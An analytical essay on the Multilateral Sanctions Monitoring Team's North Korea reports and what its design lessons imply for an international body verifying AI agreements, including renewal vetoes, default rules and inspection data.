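On 16 October 2024, less than six months after the UN panel on North Korea closed, 11 governments announced that they would monitor the sanctions themselves. Their Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) consists of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Security Council resolution created the team, so Russia cannot end it with a veto, and no government outside the group has to treat its findings as official.

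The team aims to help states apply existing UN sanctions by publishing information about breaches, according to its founding statement, quoted in MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). A steering committee of the member governments first met in Washington in February 2025. Security Council Report has suggested that the team release more information about how it operates, which would help outsiders understand how its 11 member governments agree on what to publish.

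### Arms and troops for Russia

The team published its first report on 29 May 2025, 13 months after the panel closed. It found that Russian-flagged ships had carried as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea to Russia in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles that year and more than 11,000 troops, who fought in Russia's Kursk region. Russia supplied air defence equipment in return, and far more refined oil than the UN cap allows.

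The UN panel's last report described one delivery of 300 containers, while the MSMT put the total since September 2023 at more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related equipment. The trade had grown in the meantime, but the team could also use its members' intelligence. However, it attributes most of the important figures to "an MSMT participating state", so readers can't tell which government supplied them or how that government obtained them.

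Outside researchers provide a partial check. The Open Source Centre, which works from public information, estimated that Russian ships had delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million munitions between August 2023 and March 2025. The team published this estimate alongside the figure of "as many as" 9 million. The centre's estimate is much lower even though it covers a longer period, but the centre seems to have counted fewer calibres, and "as many as" gives only an upper limit.

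The evidence on missiles is stronger. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of five missiles in Ukraine and identified them as North Korean. One contained parts marked "113", which may refer to the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, Russia fired it within months of its manufacture.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and false identities

The team published its second report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), on 22 October 2025. It estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Three months after the report, the United States said North Korea had since stolen another $400 million, according to Global Sanctions.

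The report also covers North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities and pass their earnings to the state. The team found such workers in at least eight countries, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China. It also identified at least 15 Chinese banks that North Korea had used to launder money from IT work or thefts.

Private companies contributed to this report, including Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The team chose not to assess how well particular companies guard against North Korean workers. That probably makes companies more willing to share data, but a regulator would want that information.

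38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the report one of the most detailed accounts of the subject but hard to use. The team listed many laundering methods without showing how they fit together, so a government can't easily tell which intermediaries to pursue first. 38 North also objects to treating IT workers as an extension of North Korea's hacking units. In 2024, thieves who were probably IT workers took $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from the online game Munchables and then struggled to move it, which professional hackers would have known how to do. Governments with few analysts of their own will find these gaps hardest to fill.

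### Workers abroad and the right of reply

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared on 16 September. Council resolutions required every country to send home North Koreans earning an income there by December 2019. The team estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It put 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some build military drones and many hold student visas. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 per cent of the workers' wages.

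The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest, so the totals alone could hardly show whether the number had risen or fallen by the next report.

Before publication, the team told 35 countries what it had found about North Korean workers on their territory and gave them a chance to respond. It printed replies that contained new, substantive information about the workers or about what the government had done. It also offered to highlight governments that could show evidence of investigations or repatriations. This process lets a government correct a mistake before the accusation becomes public and gives it a reason to act. But the team decides which replies are substantive, so it may not print a reply that only denies a finding.

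*Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports Laos's July 2026 response, including some of its denials. Laos confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans identified in the second report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and said all of them had left by 2025. It said several of the companies the team had listed did not exist. It also said it had set up a national committee to investigate the IT workers and apply the UN's rules.

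An annex to the third report lists "actions resulting from" the team's work. According to Greig, the team credited four countries with taking meaningful steps after the second report. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering IT workers' earnings and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents and investigated two other people. The examples from Vietnam and Laos include sanctions that the United States imposed in March 2026 on companies and people there.

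Argentina and Pakistan provide the best evidence that the reports have an effect, because neither belongs to the team. The American sanctions are weaker evidence because the United States helped produce the report and might have imposed the same sanctions based on its own intelligence.

### The sanctions of October 2026

On 12 October the European Union added three people and four entities to its own North Korea sanctions list, bringing it to 80 people and 25 entities (The Korea Times' *EU adds 3 individuals, 4 entities to N. Korea sanctions list* (2026)). The additions included Samolet Group, a Russian property developer, and a technician who, the EU said, had gone to Russia to help Russian forces use North Korean missiles (The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown* (2026)). Ten European countries outside the EU, including Norway,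 Serbia and Ukraine, later aligned themselves with the decision (The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026)).

On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and one entity over the IT worker schemes (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). Those sanctioned included two Russians accused of laundering millions of dollars in cryptocurrency (Greig, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, 2026). Australia also imposed sanctions that month. The 11 governments and the EU said that all these measures "build on" the team's reporting (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions*, 2026).

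These sanctions rest on national or EU law, which limits their reach. 春夏冬 (2026) points out in *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定* that the American measures cover assets in the United States and dealings with Americans, but not assets inside Russia or China, where most of the workers are. A UN listing would oblige every country to freeze a person's assets, but Russia or China can block the listing in the sanctions committee.

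### How the team differs from the panel

| | UN panel of experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Eight experts whom the Secretary-General appointed | 11 governments |
| Independence | Experts worked for the UN, not for their governments | Governments decide what to investigate and publish |
| Sources | Governments, public information, the experts' own enquiries and visits | Members' intelligence, public information, companies and civil society groups |
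| Asking states for information | Could write to any state on the Council's behalf, but not compel an answer | Can write to any state, but without the Council's backing |
| Frequency | Usually two reports a year, across the sanctions | Three reports in two years, each on one main subject |
| Link to the sanctions committee | Reported to it and suggested names for the UN list | No formal link, but Council members can bring it the reports |
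| Exposure to a veto | Needed a new resolution every year | None |

### Is the team partial or illegitimate?

North Korea's foreign ministry rejected the third report within a week. It called the team an American-backed "ghost group" that was interfering unlawfully in North Korea's economic ties (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). It also accused the team of fabricating the report and violating the UN Charter by presenting ordinary, lawful cooperation as illegal, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026).

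The legal accusation against the team is weak, because governments don't need a UN mandate to collect and publish information about each other, and the team doesn't claim any power to compel answers. The ban on North Korean labour comes from Council resolutions that China and Russia voted for, so North Korea cannot make the work lawful by calling it normal.

After the October sanctions, the ministry said that the United States and its partners had no way to prove that sanctions worked, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported. This is a better point, because the team's reports document how North Korea evades the sanctions, which helps enforcement but does not show that the sanctions restrain its weapons programmes.

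The more serious criticism of the team itself is that it is partial. Its members are the United States and countries allied or closely aligned with it. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, although the third report names many African countries and several Southeast Asian ones. The first report also treats as fact that Russia ended the UN panel to avoid scrutiny, which the public evidence doesn't prove.

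None of this makes the team's figures wrong. Its second report also covers members' own territory, describing people in the United States and Japan who helped North Korean IT workers. But a government finds it much less awkward to expose a private facilitator than to admit that it has broken the sanctions itself, so this is only weak evidence that the team is impartial.

Some Council members doubt the team's authority. Security Council Report suggests that the team's supporters could respond by expanding its membership and inviting its representatives to discuss the findings at an informal meeting with Council members. Neither step would need a resolution, so Russia could not veto either. Adding members from outside the American alliances would probably improve the team's credibility most, but those states would have to be willing to accuse China and Russia in public.

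The team's defenders can reply that the UN panel was also political. Its experts usually included a Russian and a Chinese national, and both governments tried to give the sanctions committee more control over the panel's appointments or reports. Neither government has a say in what the MSMT publishes.

This is a good defence of the team's ability to finish a report, but less so of its authority. Russia and China found it harder to dismiss a panel finding as Western propaganda when it had survived objections from the panel's Russian and Chinese members. The 11 governments asked the Council to restore the panel "in the same strength and structure" when they released the team's second report, according to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by New Zealand's foreign ministry. They repeated the request with the third, according to Mr. Sanctions'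 *September 16, 2026* (2026), so they probably don't think obstruction had made the panel useless.

### What the team replaced

The team has replaced much of the panel's public reporting. It has published far more than the panel did on the arms trade with Russia, although readers have to take more of it on trust. It has also found a workable way to put allegations to governments, at least those that want to answer.

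The team's coverage has more gaps. Eleven months passed between its second and third reports, and none of the three is mainly about North Korea's coal exports, which the Council banned in 2017. In June 2026, a human rights group in Seoul and the British research group Data Desk reported that the trade had recovered without UN oversight, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Closer ties with China and Russia might have revived the trade even if UN monitoring had continued, but a panel reporting twice a year would have been well placed to track the recovery.

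The team has not taken over the panel's formal role as investigator and adviser to the sanctions committee. Governments that distrust the United States have also lost a source of evidence that it and its partners did not control.

The team may also be vulnerable even though no veto can end it, because it depends on its members' willingness to keep sharing intelligence. A government seeking a deal with North Korea might prefer to hold back an embarrassing report. The team often doesn't name the government that supplied a finding, so outsiders can't tell how much information it would lose if an important member stopped contributing.

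## What this means for an international body that verifies AI agreements

No international organisation yet inspects AI development. Since 2025 governments have set up a scientific panel and agreed on an emergency channel, and researchers have published a full draft treaty that provides for inspectors. Whoever designs a verification body will have to decide how long it lasts, who appoints its leaders, who pays for it and who lets its inspectors in. At the UN, each of these decisions gave some state a way to stop the monitors.

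### What governments have agreed so far

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. The Security Council has no role in the panel, so no permanent member has a veto over it. The Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Each year they write one summary of existing research, which may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. The UN supports the panel from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions if these are public.

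The resolution is less clear about how the panel ends. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide on the panel's continuation at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, but the paragraph doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The panel would probably continue, because the resolution establishes it without an end date. A government that wanted to end the panel could still argue that continuing it required a new decision.

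The United States opposed the panel but did not stop the appointments in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the US representative complained that the selection was not transparent and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's survival so far is weak evidence about how powerful states would treat an inspectorate, because the panel summarises published research and does not threaten anyone's secrets.

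The United States and China have also started talking about AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. After a second summit in Washington in September, the two governments were to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of dialogue in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention inspections. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

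Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these arrangements needs a vote to continue, but either government can end the channel by not answering.

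On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the Security Council for international safeguards on AI. Amodei wanted governments to work out how to verify what AI models can do, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure". China called for shared governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). Britain said it would seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. If the Council itself created an inspectorate with the usual one-year mandate, China and the United States could each veto its renewal while it was inspecting them.

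### A draft treaty with inspectors

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

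The treaty would have no end date, so no state could shut down the coalition by blocking a renewal. But an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the monitoring.

In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could tighten the limits on training at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This rule would bring back the reverse veto on a smaller scale. If inspectors discovered that training runs below the limit had become dangerous, a government profiting from them could refuse its approval and wait a month for the old limit to return.

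The draft also requires its Executive Council to approve challenge inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre. Even if the Council approved one, the inspected state could reject individual inspectors. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but under that treaty no single state can block an inspection.

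The Executive Council also needs consensus to adopt the budget and to appoint the director-general, whose four-year term can be renewed once. The article on these powers provides for no acting head or carried-over budget if the two governments disagree. One government acting alone could not recall the director-general, but it could refuse a second term, which would give a director-general a reason not to offend either government.

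Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both countries unfiltered, and both would also keep watching each other with satellites and other intelligence. If the body stopped working, they could fall back on their own monitoring. Smaller members, with weaker intelligence services, would lose more.

### The IAEA as a standing inspectorate

Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it and the OPCW as the strongest precedents for binding commitments with inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency convened by the UN. The United States and China would negotiate an initial form of the agency by 2028.

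The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, has no expiry date. The agency's 35-state board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. The board could therefore refer Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 without Russia's or China's consent.

| | UN scientific panel | MIRI draft treaty | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | No stated end, possible review in 2027–28 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
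| Voting | Majority of the General Assembly | Consensus of the Executive Council | Majority of the board on most questions |
| Appointments | Assembly appoints 40 experts for three years | Executive Council appoints the director-general for four years | Board appoints the director-general for four years, with the approval of the members' conference |
| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Dues from Executive Council members | Dues from all members and voluntary contributions |
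| Security Council | No role | States may appeal to it before sabotage or force | Board reports breaches to it |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acquired its powers gradually. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), but 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it and its inspections can be intrusive. An AI body could likewise start with one narrow task, such as counting chips, and an unlimited term. Later disputes between governments would then be about its tasks rather than its existence.

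An unlimited term doesn't give inspectors the power to enter a site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works with states' consent and cannot enforce anything alone, and that an AI equivalent would face the same limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports other common criticisms of the comparison, including that AI develops quickly and that it has not caused the kind of shared alarm that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

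AI capabilities are also harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but nobody can count an AI model's capabilities. Testing what a model can do may take an evaluator about as capable as the model, whereas an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. Monitoring compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform, avoids part of this problem because chips are physical objects.

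### The argument, premise by premise

The case against putting a verification body's survival to a vote goes like this:

1. The body will sometimes report against a powerful member.
2. That member will gain from silence.
3. If the body needs that member's vote to continue, the member can end it when the others need it most.
4. So the body's existence should not depend on that vote.

The first premise holds even if nobody cheats, because inspections produce false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. A chip count could fail either check because of a clerical error or a broken meter. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If five countries each had 20, and one inspection in a hundred wrongly raised an alarm,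 the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year would be 63 per cent. The leading AI states have the most to inspect, so many of the alarms would concern them.

The second premise is too strong. When Russia ended the panel on North Korea, it gave up nothing it valued. A member that closed an AI verification body would lose sight of its rivals' data centres, and the rivals would probably take the closure as a sign of cheating. Suppose a government values watching its rivals at 5. On the same scale, a report on a minor breach might do it 3 points of harm, and it would put up with that. A report that exposed a secret training programme might do it 8 points of harm, and it would rather have no inspectors. The premise is false for most reports, but the argument only needs it to hold for the most serious ones, and it does.

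A government may also exploit a renewal deadline even if it has nothing to hide. In 2002, the United States held up the renewal of a police mission in Bosnia to win protection from the International Criminal Court. The danger in a renewal vote is therefore somewhat wider than the second premise suggests.

The third premise depends on when the mandate expires. A member can end the body at a convenient moment only if the mandate expires after the inspectors find something and before the other members can act on it. With annual renewals, the next deadline is on average six months away, which may be soon enough to stop an investigation in progress. The risk also grows with the number of states whose consent the body needs. If each of five states independently had a 2 per cent chance of blocking any given renewal, the body would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. If closing the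 body instead required three of the five to vote for it, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, its chance of surviving ten years would be about 99.9 per cent. Governments vote with their allies, so the second figure is too optimistic, but the difference would remain large.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a body without a renewal vote would still be created and be able to work. The main objections are to this assumption.

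### Leaving, updating and cooperating

Powerful states may join only if they can leave. Given what Kratsios told the Security Council, it is hard to imagine the present American government accepting permanent inspections. But a right to leave is different from a power to close the body for everyone. If a state withdraws, the others keep the inspectors, the records and the right to check one another. They also know which state withdrew and when, so they know whom to worry about.

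The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a state to withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which it must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A government that had decided to race ahead would probably refuse, and the draft then relies on the threat of sanctions, sabotage or attack. A gentler rule might require only that inspections continue during the notice period, which would be easier to accept and would still give the other members a year's warning.

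This answer works less well in a small group. If either the United States or China left, the rest might see little point in limiting their own training. If one of those two would accept only a body that expires every year, the others should compare that body with having no inspectors. An annual mandate could then be worth having, especially if the members used the time to build something that would outlast it.

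AI also changes quickly enough to make permanent rules outdated. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, so a limit that was strict at the start could become much too loose. This is a good reason to review the limit often, but not to put an end date on the inspectors' mandate, because ending the mandate would not update the limit.

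The limit needs its own default, though. If it expired every year, one state could block a replacement and leave no limit. If it stayed in force until everyone agreed to tighten it, one state could keep a loose limit in place, the same problem as Caron's reverse veto. A schedule would avoid both outcomes. For example, the limit could fall by two-thirds each year unless a majority voted to keep it unchanged.

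The hardest objection to answer is that inspectors see little without the cooperation of the state they are inspecting. The IAEA has kept its mandate in Iran but has lacked the access it needs since June 2025. An unlimited term would not have secured that access, but it does allow inspectors to return without a new resolution when the politics change, and it leaves someone responsible for officially reporting in the meantime that they were kept out.

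Better technology might reduce dependence on visits. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss verification through oversight, proofs and the computing infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Keeping any equipment inside a data centre would still require the owner's permission.

### A body with five members

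Suppose five states own most of the world's AI chips and agree to limit the size of training runs. They set up a verification body with a budget of $100 million a year, of which State A pays $40 million. The body's inspectors install meters in large data centres. One March, the inspectors find that a site in State A has used far more electricity than its declared work can explain. State A insists the reading is wrong and tries to stop the investigation.

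How far it gets depends on which of these four designs the members chose:

- **Annual renewal by unanimity:** All five must agree each year to continue, and must also agree on appointments, budgets and reports.
- **Indefinite term:** The body continues until all five agree to close it, but everything else still needs unanimity.
- **Majority to end:** The body continues unless three of the five vote to close it, and any three can make appointments, pass a budget and publish a report.
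- **Coalition outside the UN:** The other four states monitor State A without its participation, as the 11 governments do with North Korea.

| Design | Non-renewal | Blocked appointments | Unpaid dues | Refused access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual renewal by unanimity | Fails: State A can close the body alone | Fails: posts stay empty | Fails: $40 million is missing, and State A can block a new budget | Fails: no inspection, and State A can block a report of its refusal |
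| Indefinite term | Holds: there is nothing to renew | Fails: posts stay empty | Fails: same as above | Fails: same as above |
| Majority to end | Holds unless State A finds two allies | Holds unless State A finds two allies | Partly holds: the others can vote to pay more | Partly holds: no inspection, but the others can report the refusal |
| Coalition outside the UN | Holds: State A has no vote, though members can leave | Holds: State A has no say | Holds: State A never paid | Fails: inspectors never had access |

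An indefinite term alone stops only one of the four attacks. State A could still disable the body without closing it, by leaving it without a director or a budget, much as Russia and China left the Iran panel without members.

Majority voting resists more of the attacks, but states would worry about which three make up the majority. If three of the five were American allies, China would expect to lose every close vote, and the United States would have the same worry if the numbers favoured China. Either might refuse to join. Requiring four votes instead of three would reassure both, but State A would then need only one ally to block an appointment.

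Default rules can provide much of the same protection without exposing any member to being outvoted. The founding agreement could keep a director in office until a successor takes over, and continue last year's budget until members agree on a new one. A reserve of $100 million would cover State A's missing $40 million a year for two and a half years. The agreement could also require the director to announce publicly, without a vote, when a state has refused access for ten days. All five governments would have to accept these rules only once, at the start, when none of them knew who would come under suspicion. Russia and China accepted a default of this kind in 2015, when they agreed to a snapback procedure that their vetoes could not stop.

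None of these rules can force State A to admit an inspector. The members could set a consequence for refusal, for instance by allowing the other four to suspend their own limits if it lasts 60 days. That would put pressure on State A, but if State A held out, it would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Sanctions might be a safer response.

The coalition is a poor first choice because it starts without access, but it is more useful as a fallback. If the agreement allowed any willing members to continue the body's work after a breakdown, using its staff and records, State A would gain less from causing a breakdown and the others could more easily refuse a bad compromise.

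### If the body closes anyway

Even a well-protected body might close, so its members should decide while they are on good terms what would happen afterward. Otherwise they would have to decide who gets one another's secrets during the dispute that closed it.

Data is the hardest part. Inspectors would see training code, chip inventories and perhaps models worth billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues would forbid them to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. That protects secrets, but if the body closed, much of the evidence would remain with the state under inspection. Similarly, in February 2021 Iran kept the recordings from the IAEA's own cameras and offered to release them only in return for sanctions relief, so the agency could not review them.

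As a compromise, the state could keep its logs while the body keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. A custodian in a neutral country could hold the fingerprints for, say, ten years. A later inspector could ask for the logs and detect any changes, although a state could still destroy the logs.

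Whistleblowers' names need stricter treatment. The MIRI draft would let people report violations confidentially, and some of them would still live under the government they had reported. If the body closed, its files on these people should go to the custodian or be destroyed, and no member government should receive them.

Meters and seals are most valuable if they never stop working. After a gap, inspectors cannot assume that the chips have stayed in place, so they have to count everything again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA describes this kind of fresh inventory as time-consuming and costly. The agreement could therefore require the equipment to keep running for 12 months after a mandate ends, and treat early removal as a breach. The body or the custodian should own the equipment so that a host cannot claim it.

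Staff begin to leave before a mandate ends if their contracts end with it, as many of the investigators of chemical attacks in Syria did in 2016. Contracts that ran six months past the end of the mandate would keep staff in place through a late renewal, or give them time to finish their reports if the mandate was not renewed. Staff would also need legal protection after they left, since a government might prosecute former inspectors for what they had learned.

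The rules for closing the body also affect whether a state wants to close it. If inspectors had to publish their unfinished findings on the day the mandate lapsed, a state could not suppress them by blocking the renewal. But unfinished findings may be wrong, and no inspectorate would remain to clear the accused state. Sending the findings confidentially to all members would be fairer and would still remove most of the benefit of a well-timed veto.

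### Where the sanctions panels are a poor guide

An AI body would inspect the states that created it, whereas the UN's panels monitored other states. The experts on North Korea, for example, could investigate Russia's conduct only where it involved dealings with North Korea, and they had no right to inspect sites in Russia. Each state in an AI agreement would have something to lose by ending the inspections, so blocked renewals might well be rarer than they have been for panels that embarrassed a permanent member.

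The panels could also do much of their work from outside the countries they were investigating. Experts traced a Malian businessman's money without entering Mali, and examined a North Korean missile in Ukraine. But a forbidden AI training run would take place in a building the suspect state controls. Outsiders may notice the electricity it uses or the chips its owner bought, but they can't tell from either what the chips were calculating. Access therefore matters more for verifying AI agreements than it did for monitoring sanctions, and a majority vote to continue the body would achieve less.

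Even the IAEA is a limited precedent for an AI verification body. It has lasted almost 70 years mainly by inspecting states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. The OPCW is a closer precedent, since its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. But both countries had decided they could do without those weapons, and neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without advanced AI.

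Arms control agreements between great powers do not usually end through a blocked renewal. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, and each side verified the other's compliance. It broke down after the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. An AI treaty between the United States and China would probably be more likely to end through withdrawal than through a blocked renewal, so its notice period for withdrawal may deserve more attention than its voting rule.

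A lapse in AI inspections would, in one respect, be more harmful than the Syrian case suggests. After Russia ended the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, seven months passed without a successor, but investigators could still establish years later who had carried out the attacks. A large training run can finish within seven months. Inspectors who returned after such a gap might work out what had happened, but the model would already exist, and its owner could have copied it.
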